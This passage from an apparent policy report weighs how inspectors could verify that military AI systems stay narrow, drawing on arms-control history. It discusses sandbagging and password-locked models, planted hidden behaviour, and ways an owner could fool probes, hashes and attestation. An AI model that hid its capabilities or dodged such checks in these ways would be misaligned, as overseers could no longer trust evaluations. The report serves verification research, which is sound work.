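| 2 inputs, 16 hidden units | Exact | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 |
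| Transformer, 8 numbers per token, 2 attention heads | Exact | 0.0156 | 0.0125 |
| Transformer, 64 numbers per token, 4 heads, 2 layers | Bound propagation | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The proof for the middle network covers every sequence of tokens it can take, plus a small margin around each. The edit reduced the surviving skill's radius from 0.034 to 0.013. For the largest network, the guarantee covers only small disturbances to the input. Changing a single token moves the input by at least 2.94, about 324 times the removal radius, so the region covered around one prompt contains no other prompt.

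These networks are much smaller than a fielded model. If the largest has the usual proportions, it has about 100,000 weights. A recogniser with 3 million would be 30 times larger, and the intrusion tool, with 7 billion, 70,000 times larger. The exact solver reached its limit at a much smaller size. It handled a network with one attention head and 8 numbers per token in 40 seconds, but ran out of time on one with two heads, 16 numbers per token and slightly longer inputs.

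Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite series of fixed tests on a model's answers can certify that a skill is gone, even if each test depends on the answers so far. In one constructed example, an edited network passed 40,401 tests, but the solver then found that the skill remained in a band 0.0006 wide between two test points. Ordinary training and editing can also produce such flaws unintentionally. Of 160 networks with four or five inputs trained and edited this way, three passed every test but kept the skill, each in a region that probably fills less than 1.5 millionths of the input space.

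The theorem does not cover random tests, which can still give a statistical limit, as 300 straight failures do. An accidental pocket of inputs small enough to escape such tests would hardly matter on a battlefield. But a password is also a tiny pocket, and its owner knows exactly which inputs to use. On a network small enough for the solver, a proof would expose the password without anyone having to guess it.

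A skill's output can stay below zero while the network still responds to the input that the skill used. Uddin and colleagues therefore also measure the largest change in output that altering a forbidden part of the input can cause. For one edited transformer, they proved that this maximum was exactly zero. For a network whose two skills shared units, they proved that the targeted skill was gone, but the maximum fell only from 63 to 10.

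Even a recogniser with no hidden capability would almost certainly fail if the inspector applied the same measure to it. The inspector would fix the whole picture except for a patch, let the patch vary freely, and ask for a proof that the label never changes. A recogniser that passed couldn't read anything written in the patch, but the patch could also contain a picture of a tank, which should change the label.

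### Why general capability is harder to certify

A certified edit needs a part of the model to disable and an exact rule for deciding whether the skill is gone. No one has found a part that is specific to general capability. Pruning experiments by Michaud and colleagues suggest that skills are spread throughout a network, and even in the 64-number transformer, a search found no separable circuit for one simple skill. Uddin and colleagues removed that skill by preventing the model from attending to certain positions in the input. If a general-purpose model uses one method for every task, an edit that removed its generality would also remove its skill at intrusion.

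There is also no agreed rule for what counts as competence. Whether a news summary is competent is a matter of judgement, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harmful abilities usually lack the kind of definition their method needs. The parties to a treaty could write a rule by fixing the 50 kinds of task from the breadth ceiling and an exact way to mark each. Fifty proofs, one for each kind, would together cover all fifty. But each proof would have to cover every way of asking for that kind of task, in any wording the model can follow, and the fifty together would not cover a fifty-first kind.

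A certificate also describes one exact set of weights. As with unlearning, a little more training may easily reverse an edit, and the proof doesn't establish how much it would take. A model's trainer can also plant hidden behaviour, and Uddin and colleagues cite a proof that outside tests can't tell a sound model from one in which a single harmless-looking update would switch on such behaviour.

### Using the tools to find violations

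These tools are much more useful to an inspector who is looking for a violation. Some features are very precise. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that was more accurate on a standard language test than the test's official labels. For the intrusion tool, the inspector could build a list of features from a broad mix of text, mark those that seem to concern tax law, cookery or French, and write prompts that activate them. If the model answers one of these prompts competently, the answer itself shows the capability, and the inspector no longer needs to defend the interpretability work.

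Probe results from the recogniser need a comparison, because even a narrow network's activations will differ between pictures of two written words. The inspector can train the same kind of probe on the recogniser and on the narrow reference model from the capability tests. If the probe identifies words much more reliably in the recogniser, that is a reason to spend more time on written questions. The inspector also needs to compare features with those from an untrained network. Ladner and Althoff cite a finding that features from networks with random weights scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as features from trained ones.

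Probes are also less reliable if the owner knows about them in advance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* counts a probe as an independent check only to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads. An owner with the weights can retrain a model until its activations look harmless to a particular probe, so the inspector should take a copy of the weights before choosing the probes.

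## Keeping a finding valid after updates

Test results, like certificates, apply to only one set of weights. If an inspector tests version 12 of the recogniser and its owner then installs version 13, the results don't cover the model now on the munition. Even if the two versions are nearly identical, the inspector can't assume they have the same abilities, since a single training example was enough to unlock abilities that the sandbagging models had hidden.

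People who test commercial models already have this problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers often modify a model after showing it to outside evaluators and before releasing it.

### How fast fielded models change

A January 9 memo from the Department of War (2026) set the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new commercial models. The memo makes meeting that deadline a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. It also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the US government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Replacing Claude took seven months, which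 suggests that the department won't always meet its 30-day target.

Narrow models can change much faster. When Project Maven first sent software for analysing drone video to Africa, staff retrained it six times in five days, according to C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). If the software mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst pressed a "train AI" button, which saved the surrounding frames. People elsewhere relabelled them, the developer retrained the model, and the new version was back in the field in about a day. According to another account, reposted by UAS Vision, the six rounds took about eight days.

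Ukrainian engineers routinely retrain their military AI models. They mostly start from free open-source models and retrain them on battle data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone, as Breaking Defense reported in 2025. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that developers prefer small models trained on small datasets because they can update them quickly, and that target recognition needs a steady supply of new data as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. In 2026 Ukraine opened a constantly updated collection of combat images to allies and companies, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*, so more organisations can now produce new versions of the models.

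Other armed forces are catching up in how quickly they can retrain their models. The US Navy used to need up to six months to teach its underwater drones to recognise a new type of mine. Its supplier, Domino Data Lab, told Reuters it had cut this to days (*US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, Navy Times, 2026). The Navy had not commented.

If a full inspection of the recogniser takes ten days, including travel and arguments about the results, the finding might stay current for months at the Navy's old pace. At Maven's pace in Africa, the owner would have installed twelve newer versions before the inspector finished. If the owner kept a separate version for each combination of 20 sectors and three types of drone, and retrained each one weekly, it would produce 3,120 versions a year. Inspectors can't test them all, so they need a way to tell which versions have changes that matter.

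### Hashes

The simplest method is to hash the software at the inspection, hash it again later, and compare the two. Mittelsteadt thinks an owner is extremely unlikely to find altered software with the same hash. He recommends the method because a hash reveals nothing about the code. An inspector could therefore keep the hash of the recogniser's weights for years without holding any secret.

A hash covers only the files that went into it. If the inspector hashed only the intrusion tool's weights, the cyber unit could change the tool's behaviour without altering the hash by rewriting the prompts behind its six menu commands, connecting it to a document search or another model, or adding an adapter in a separate file. An adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters can be smaller than 20 megabytes, about a thousandth of the model's size. The inspector should therefore hash everything the system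 loads, including prompts, settings and the list of tools it may call. Prompts and settings stored on another server, such as the fusion platform's gateway, need their own hashes.

Harmless changes, such as rounding the weights to fewer bits or encrypting the model, also alter the hash. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its drones to stop Russia from copying it. If every drone had its own encryption key, 500 identical models would produce 500 different encrypted files, so the inspector would have to hash the model after decryption.

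The owner could also show the inspector the approved file while the munition runs a different one. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a system with a device that periodically hashes its code and broadcasts the result. That wouldn't suit the recogniser, which has no radio, and few armies would want a munition that transmits. The owner could also rig the device to keep repeating the old hash.

An inspector with the munition on a bench can do better by sending it a new random number and requesting a hash of that number combined with the munition's entire memory. The munition can't have computed the answer in advance, but it could still compute it from a hidden copy of the approved software. To prevent this, the inspector first fills all the unused memory with random data. A munition that holds a second model won't have room for all of that data, so its answer will be wrong. This works only if the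 inspector knows how much memory there is, which requires the search for extra chips described earlier.

### Signed updates and attestation

Many devices accept an update only if it carries a valid digital signature, which the supplier creates with a secret key and the device checks with a matching public key. This keeps out malware and unauthorised edits by a depot technician. It doesn't stop the owner from changing the software, because the owner holds the secret key or can order the supplier to use it. A signed update may therefore contain a general-purpose model.

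A treaty could require a second signature from the inspectors, so that the recogniser would load only versions both sides had approved. But this would give a rival a veto over a weapon's software in wartime. A milder rule would require the owner to record the hash of each update in a log that neither side can edit. The owner could then update at will, and inspectors would know which versions existed and could ask for any of them later. Scher and Thiergart discuss audit trails of this kind and suggest that they might eventually show whether one model is a slightly modified copy of another.

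Attestation goes further by having the device itself report what it is running. Scher and Thiergart describe how this could work with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The processor hashes the model's code and weights as they run and signs the result with a secret key built into the chip. An inspector can compare this hash with the one from the earlier tests, and the two will differ if the owner is running a different model from the one tested.

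Attestation can still miss a changed prompt or a new tool if these are outside the isolated part. The greater problem is that the owner has the device, and a state that extracts the secret key from one chip can sign any report it likes. Scher and Thiergart note that NVIDIA did not design its version of attestation to withstand advanced physical attacks, and they doubt that existing chips are secure against a state. They expect that redesigning the chips, if necessary, could take several years.

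*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar judgement. It includes these chip features among six possible layers of verification, but lists untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem. A state would have little reason to believe a report signed by a chip its rival designed, and the paper leaves open how to check that a finished chip matches its published design. Its proposals concern data centres with thousands of AI chips, so they might help with the fusion platform but not with a munition.

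### Listening to the hardware

Mittelsteadt's last method needs no access to the code. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals, known as Van Eck radiation, that vary with what the computer is processing. After an inspection, the owner would let inspectors attach a sensor that learns the system's normal signals. If the sensor later picked up an unfamiliar pattern, the inspectors would return. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that used nearly the same idea to detect injected malware more than 99% of the time.

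Malware adds new instructions, but a retrained recogniser does the same multiplications in the same order with different numbers, so its signals would probably look much the same. So would those of a language model with a new prompt. The sensor has a better chance of noticing a second model running on the same chip. A detection would show that something had changed, and inspectors would have to find out what.

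False alarms would be a serious problem. Mittelsteadt warns that signals also change as circuits age, and that power lines and radar jammers can disturb them. Most front lines have such sources of interference. If the sensors wrongly flagged 1% of unchanged munitions as changed each day, a fleet of 500 would produce five false alarms daily.

The table assumes that the inspector hashed only the weights, that the owner controls the signing key, and that nobody has broken the attesting chip.

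| Change | Hash of weights | Signed updates | Attestation | Emission sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Caught | Missed | Caught | Probably missed |
| Added adapter | Missed | Missed | Caught if the report covers every file loaded | Possibly caught |
| Changed prompt | Missed | Missed | Missed if the prompt comes from outside | Probably missed |
| New tool connection | Missed | Missed | Missed if the tool runs elsewhere | Possibly caught |

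### Which changes should trigger a new inspection

The treaty has to say which changes end a finding. A rule based on the size of the change would be a mistake, since a small adapter can add more ability than a month of retraining on vehicles. The kind of change is a better guide. A new inspection would be due when the owner:

- replaces the base model, or adds any model or weight file;
- trains on data from outside the declared task, or on free text written by another model;
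- widens what the system can accept or produce, for example by letting the recogniser write sentences instead of choosing among 16 labels;
- adds a connection to a model or tool, or changes the model behind an existing connection;
- adds memory or a receiver.

Routine retraining of the recogniser could go ahead if the owner logged the hash and kept the training pictures for inspection. Labels chosen from 16 vehicle types are very unlikely to teach it anything like programming. Inspectors could pick a few retrained versions at random and compare each with the last version they fully inspected. If they compared each only with the version just before it, they could miss many small changes adding up to a large one.

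Some changes need no notice under a narrowness limit. Maven's operators could set how confident the software had to be before it flagged an object, and might lower the threshold from 80% to 20% to see things they would otherwise miss. This greatly changes what an analyst sees, but not what the model can do. The intrusion tool would get no such exemption, because its model already has broad abilities that almost any training could bring out.

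The January memo requires new systems to have documented interfaces so that outside companies can attach components without the main contractor's help. This would make these triggers easier to apply because inspectors could find the connections more easily, but harder because someone could replace the model without telling the contractor.

### Sampling a fleet

Even a perfect hash check takes time if inspectors must open every munition. They can check a random sample instead. If a fleet has *N* units, the owner has altered *d* of them, and the inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is

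1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every unit checked is unaltered. With 500 munitions, 25 of them altered, checking 56 gives a 95% chance of finding one, provided the check never misses an altered unit. The sample has to grow quickly when fewer are altered.

| Altered units out of 500 | Units to check for a 95% chance |
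|---|---|
| 25 | 56 |
| 10 | 129 |
| 5 | 225 |
| 2 | 388 |
| 1 | 475 |

Five altered munitions may not matter militarily, in which case Nitze's standard would not require inspectors to find them. The parties could agree on the smallest breach worth finding and set the sample size to match. Inspectors could also visit more often. If five units are altered, one random check of 56 units has only a 45% chance of finding at least one of them. Four such checks a year, each with a new random sample, would raise that to about 91% if the owner left the units altered.

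The 95% chance of detection assumes that the check never misses. If it catches only half of the altered units it examines, as a capability test might, the chance falls to about 77%. The owner also mustn't have time to reinstall the approved software. Reloading a file can take minutes, so inspectors would have to choose the units and take control of them almost at once. A day's notice may be too short to hide a missile, but it would be long enough to reload the software.

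Random sampling also makes no use of how updates spread. If the owner sends a new model to all 25 munitions in one sector, checking one munition from every sector will find it. The fusion platform is a single installation, so sampling doesn't help there.

### Gambling machines

Regulators of gambling machines already check that thousands of devices in daily use run approved software. Nevada licenses both the companies that make the machines and the casinos that operate them. The manufacturer submits each machine and its software for approval, and must seek approval again for modifications. State law lets agents of the Gaming Control Board enter casinos, inspect machines and take them away for examination. An agent can compute a signature for the program in a machine and compare it with the approved version's signature.

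The regulator examines a casino gaming machine's program once, in a laboratory, to determine whether it is fair. Checks on the casino floor only establish that the program is still the same, so nobody has to judge fairness from the machine's behaviour. A narrowness inspection could be divided in the same way, with a long examination of the recogniser followed by short checks in depots.

Even this system has failed. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer whose job at the regulator included looking for flaws in such software, altered some slot machines to pay out when somebody inserted coins in a particular order, a trigger that resembles a password lock.

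This system depends on conditions that don't exist between rival states. Manufacturers and casinos accept unwelcome inspections because they can't do business without a licence, but no authority can withhold a licence from a state that wants to arm itself. Nevada's agents don't need an invitation, whereas treaty inspectors can enter only where and when the treaty allows, and the host can still turn them away if it accepts a diplomatic dispute. Gambling regulators also see all of the software, and armed forces would resist giving inspectors that access. Military updates may also be more frequent, since a slot machine can run the same program for years and a vehicle recogniser may need a new one next week.

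A defence ministry has most of these powers over its own contractors. It could approve each version, keep the hashes, and send auditors to depots without warning. An ally might accept the results, but a rival would have to trust the ministry's auditors unless the treaty let the rival's inspectors choose some of the munitions and repeat the check.

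## How earlier arms control checked that a weapon lacked a capability

Rival states have agreed to random checks of this kind before. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors at some Soviet bases could choose one sealed launch canister, the tube that holds a missile, and have the Soviets open it to confirm that the missile inside was not a banned SS-20. Governments have argued over several other claims that a weapon lacked a capability, and have accepted some kinds of evidence much more readily than others.

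### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

The SS-20 carried three warheads and could reach targets 5,000 kilometres away. The SS-25 carried one warhead and had a range of 10,500 kilometres, which put it outside the INF Treaty. Accounts differ on how alike the two missiles looked. Fujimoto and Benz call them "externally identical". The US inspection agency's history, in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, says only that their first stages were physically similar and that their canisters were similar in size and weight. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The treaty's text, in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, let each side build a missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage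 of a banned missile.

The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the United States worried that a canister there might conceal an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the test the two sides agreed on:

1. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors visited one base of each kind and measured the fast neutrons coming through the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
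2. At a converted base, inspectors measured the outside of each canister in the same way while the escorts watched.
3. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed. If it wasn't, the Soviets had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could then choose one canister at random for the Soviets to open.

If every warhead gives off about the same number of neutrons, three warheads should produce roughly three times the reading of one, so a 50% margin left plenty of room for error. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference abstract from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that no other check in the treaty covered the weapons' nuclear parts.

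The detector counted warheads but did not identify missiles, so an SS-20 with two of its three warheads removed might have passed. Inspectors guarded against this by opening a canister at random. If three of the nine canisters at a base held such missiles, one inspection would have a one-in-three chance of finding one, and five inspections together would have an 87% chance.

The canister could plausibly hold only an SS-20 or an SS-25, and both sides had seen measurements of each, but a munition's memory can hold any model that fits. To cheat on the neutron test, an SS-20 would also have had to lose two-thirds of its warheads to give the same reading as an SS-25. A model, however, can be trained to fail an inspector's questions without losing the ability being tested. Some of the procedure does carry over to software. The benchmark readings served the same purpose as the reference models in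 a capability test, and opening a random canister is like picking a munition from stock.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union kept assembling SS-25s at Votkinsk, where it had also assembled SS-20s. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate for 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. Counting warheads there would not have helped, since missiles normally receive their warheads after they leave the factory.

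Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the inspectors watched every truck that left. The detailed procedures are in the December 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors measured every vehicle but let railcars and lorry cargo sections shorter than 14 metres pass unopened, presumably because a complete SS-20 would not fit. The Soviets had to give 30 minutes' notice of anything longer and state whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. If it did, the inspectors could measure the canister and use an X-ray system called CargoScan to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened.

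The Soviets disputed the use of CargoScan even after signing the agreement. In March 1990 they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar that held a missile, and the car sat in an inspection building for more than a week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They then removed it and two others unscanned. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both sides spent five days at Votkinsk, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. During the dispute, the Soviets opened the first canister at the inspectors' request. An inspector whose test of an AI model is disputed can't settle the matter by looking inside, because a file of weights shows only numbers.

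The 14-metre rule resembles the memory argument for small devices, since inspectors didn't need to know what was in a lorry too short to hold the missile. Nobody could make an SS-20 shorter, so the rule worked as well when monitoring ended in 2001 as it had in 1988. The memory argument is less durable because developers keep finding ways to make useful language models smaller.

### Instruments that could do only one job

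In the INF arrangements, the closest thing to a rule that a device have only narrow capabilities applied to the inspectors' own equipment. Each side worried that the other's instruments might also be useful for spying. The 1989 agreement let the inspected side reject any device that could perform "functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty".

The Americans had to bring three neutron detectors. The Soviets chose one to buy and had 30 days to examine it before deciding whether to allow that type. They could then partly dismantle the others in the Americans' presence, without damaging them. The approved detectors stayed in sealed containers, in a store that neither side could open alone. The inspectors' radios for perimeter patrols were not allowed to contain components that let them work on any frequency but the agreed one, and the host could examine the radios at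 any time.

Both governments therefore accepted that a device lacked abilities beyond its declared job, because the devices were simple and an engineer could take one apart. A radio built for one frequency lacks the parts to use others. Many modern radios set their frequency in software, so the same rule would be much harder to check today. The two-key store also prevented changes after the examination. An armed force could let an inspector buy a recogniser and dismantle it, but it could hardly keep all its munitions under a rival's lock.

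### The launchers at Aegis Ashore

According to Russia Matters, the US government began accusing Russia in 2014 of breaching the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, and Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. One of these concerned Aegis Ashore, an American missile-defence system with a site in Romania and another under construction in Poland. Its interceptors launch from the Mk 41, a set of vertical launch tubes that American warships also use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty had banned a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk.

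In December 2017 the State Department replied that the fielded Aegis Ashore system lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch an offensive missile such as the Tomahawk. The claim was partly about software, and Russia had no right to check it because the treaty's inspections had ended 16 years earlier.

The INF Treaty judged weapons partly by their type and test record. It exempted interceptors of a type developed and tested solely against objects "not located on the surface of the earth". Once a state had tested one launcher with a ground-launched cruise missile, every launcher of that type counted as tested. Russia regarded the land-based Mk 41 launcher in Aegis Ashore as the same launcher used on American ships, while the United States regarded Aegis Ashore as a different system.

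On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres from a Mk 41 launcher in California. The Pentagon said the test system was not the same as Aegis Ashore. The test showed that a land-based Mk 41 could fire a cruise missile with the right equipment, but not that the Aegis Ashore site in Romania could do so as then equipped. Project Naptime similarly showed that GPT-4 Turbo could do more when given tools, with its weights unchanged.

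In January 2022, the United States replied in writing to Russian demands, and the reply leaked to the press. The United States said it was prepared to discuss a way to confirm that there were no Tomahawk missiles at the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland, in return for similar checks at two Russian missile bases. Russia invaded Ukraine about four weeks later.

The American offer replaced the earlier claim with one that was easier to check. An inspector can look into a launch tube and see whether it holds a Tomahawk, but would struggle to confirm that the launcher's software could never fire one. The equivalent check for AI would confirm that no general-purpose model is on a machine today, without asking whether the machine could run one. This would be weaker than the American offer because a model can be sent over a network, while a Tomahawk has to be physically delivered.

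The rule about types would suit software better. Under a treaty, once any copy of a model has shown a capability, every system running the same weights could count as having it, no matter how many tests on the owner's own machines failed to show it. The parties would still have to agree on how much fine-tuning makes a model a different type.

### Converted launchers and bombers under New START

Treaties on long-range nuclear weapons also required inspectors to confirm that items were absent. Under START I, signed in 1991, inspectors could confirm the number of declared items at a site and "the absence of any other item of inspection", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*. They used agreed sizes to rule out containers too small to hold such an item. New START, which limited US and Russian long-range weapons until it expired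 in February 2026, let inspectors measure neutrons to confirm that an object was not nuclear. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports the first use in Russia of a new detector for these measurements.

UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) rehearsed a similar check for an imagined treaty that would remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites at certain bases. Its inspectors used active radiation sources, which irradiate an object and can reveal material that gives off little radiation of its own. A nuclear warhead needs uranium or plutonium, so an object with neither can't be one. General-purpose models have no such distinctive ingredient. Checking for enough memory to run one is a poor substitute, because many narrow systems also have that much.

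Converted weapons were harder to verify. New START let each side stop counting a launcher or bomber once it had made the weapon incapable of nuclear use. In February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, Russia's foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the United States had done this to 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, the treaty's limit, so counting these 97 would have put it well over.

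On the submarines, American technicians had removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the hatches shut. On the bombers, they had removed equipment that a crew needs to use nuclear weapons. Russian officials complained that the United States could reverse these steps, while the United States maintained that its procedures met the treaty's terms. Russia repeated the complaint in 2023 when it suspended its participation in the treaty.

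The B-52H was the only bomber in Russia's 2018 complaint. The United States had also converted the B-1B, partly by welding metal sleeves into the points where pylons for nuclear cruise missiles would attach. Russia may have left the B-1B out because an inspector can see a weld and judge how long it would take to undo, though it could also have had other reasons.

Russia's complaint about the B-52H was in effect about how easily the removed capability could be restored. Both sides could see that the parts were missing, but they disagreed about how much that mattered when someone could put them back. A cyber unit that suppressed its tool's wider abilities would face the same objection. Engineers can at least estimate how long it takes to refit a gas generator, and the submarine would probably have to be in port. An inspector can't estimate how long it would take to restore an ability suppressed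 in a model's weights without trying to restore it.

### Chemicals and microbes

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to hold toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and only in types and amounts that fit those purposes. A state may keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, for research, medicine and protection. Thiodiglycol is used in some inks, but it can also be made into mustard gas in one chemical step. The convention's inspectors visit declared plants, compare records with stocks and can analyse samples. If a plant buys 100 tonnes of thiodiglycol and can account for 60 in the ink it sells, it must explain where the other 40 went.

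The quantity of material held gives inspectors physical evidence of its purpose. The number of copies of an AI model is very little evidence of purpose, because copying a model takes almost no effort. Logs of what operators asked a system to do would be a closer equivalent, but they show only how it has been used so far.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present. They add that some past inspection regimes never had to develop that kind of judgement.

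The chemical inspectors have also had trouble with what states don't declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction. But in 2020 the organisation's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in March 2017. The convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site, but none ever has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such rights go unused when the suspect has a powerful patron.

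Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites. A narrowness treaty that covered only declared systems would have the same weakness, because inspectors could confirm that every declared recogniser was narrow and still miss a general-purpose system at an undeclared site.

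The Biological Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose, but no body checks compliance. The Soviet Union, a founding party, secretly ran a very large weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, lists disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls among the causes, but also stresses the technology, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent.

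Microbes also resemble software in being easy to copy. A state can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, so finding only a small amount doesn't show that the state's intentions are harmless. But a weapons programme needs to produce and load the agent, and that work may leave traces, whereas a state that wanted to field an undeclared general-purpose model might need only a computer it already had.

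### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that inspectors would have to visit some sites. Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley argues that no technical expert had produced either number. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The negotiators failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

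Suppose 50 tremors a year remained unexplained after instrument monitoring, and one of them was a secret test. Inspecting three sites chosen at random would give a 6% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give a 14% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but even seven visits would not come close to guaranteeing detection. A government can calculate how much four more visits would improve the odds, but it still has to decide whether that improvement is worth blocking a treaty.

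Daley also describes how opponents of a test ban used the fact that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The science did not determine what standard of verification either side set. Opponents assumed that digging a cavity would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters pointed out how hard the digging would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

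A narrowness limit would invite the same argument. A government worried only about large breaches would accept checks on a small random sample of munitions, while one that insisted on finding a single altered munition would want nearly all of them checked. Opponents of the treaty could always describe a password lock that inspectors had not yet detected. Daley thinks tests agreed in advance, with independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty, would make it harder to keep raising the standard. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing ideas that went into the monitoring system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The process took two decades, and Daley accepts that work on AI must be faster.

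### Scoring verification in 31 agreements

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues and published by Uppsala University, tries to measure how demanding verification arrangements are. It scores 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features: the number of checking mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, whether the inspectors are independent, whether inspections start automatically, what the agreement says about satellites and other national monitoring, and how many stages of a weapon's life it covers. The number of mechanisms and the amount of access count most.

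| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles | 53.74 |
| JCPOA | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological and toxin weapons | 18.82 |
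| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but the Biological Weapons Convention's low score doesn't fit that pattern. Wan and colleagues think politics explains such exceptions better than danger does. The highest scores went mostly to treaties between Washington and Moscow, where both sides had the same reasons and the same ability to insist on strict checks.

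The scores come from a two-day workshop in April 2026 and depend on weights the researchers chose, though readers can change the weights in an online tool. The scores measure how a treaty was designed, not whether its checks could settle a particular claim. New START has the second-highest score, yet Russia said it could not confirm that the converted bombers and launch tubes were incapable of nuclear use.

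Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty and New START, had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. That record would not include attempts that nobody detected. His optimism about verifying AI applies to large training runs on thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a model running on a munition.

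Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely on reporting duties and on events that trigger a check, because deep access to systems and training data would be harder to arrange and justify. Reporting and triggered checks might be enough for a rule on declaring large models. A rule that systems must be narrow depends on deep access more than most rules, because a declaration alone can't show that a system is narrow.

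Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A treaty's list of 50 kinds of task, its limit on memory and its library of published models would all need regular revision, and each revision would reopen the argument about how much certainty is enough.

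## Giving inspectors access without giving away secrets

Inspectors become more certain about a weapon by examining it more closely, but its owner has good reasons to limit a rival's access. Each check requires different access and exposes something different that a rival could exploit.

| Check | What the inspector sees | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | Models, suppliers, datasets | Which suppliers to hack, and which parts have known flaws |
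| Tracing links | Network diagram, firewall rules, logs | Which sensors feed the platform, and where to break in |
| Hardware | Boards, memory, camera, receivers | How far the camera sees, and which frequencies to jam |
| Live system | Screens, and answers to test inputs | Target lists, and vehicles the system misses |
| Weights | The whole model | How to disguise a tank so that the model overlooks it |

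The weights are the most sensitive item. With a copy of the recogniser, a rival's engineers could calculate which changes to a picture of a tank best prevent the model from recognising it, then paint their tanks accordingly. They could test millions of patterns without the owner knowing. Even a component list can reveal secrets. If the intrusion tool's list includes records of past intrusions, opponents learn that somebody has already been inside a network, possibly theirs.

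### Transparency against security

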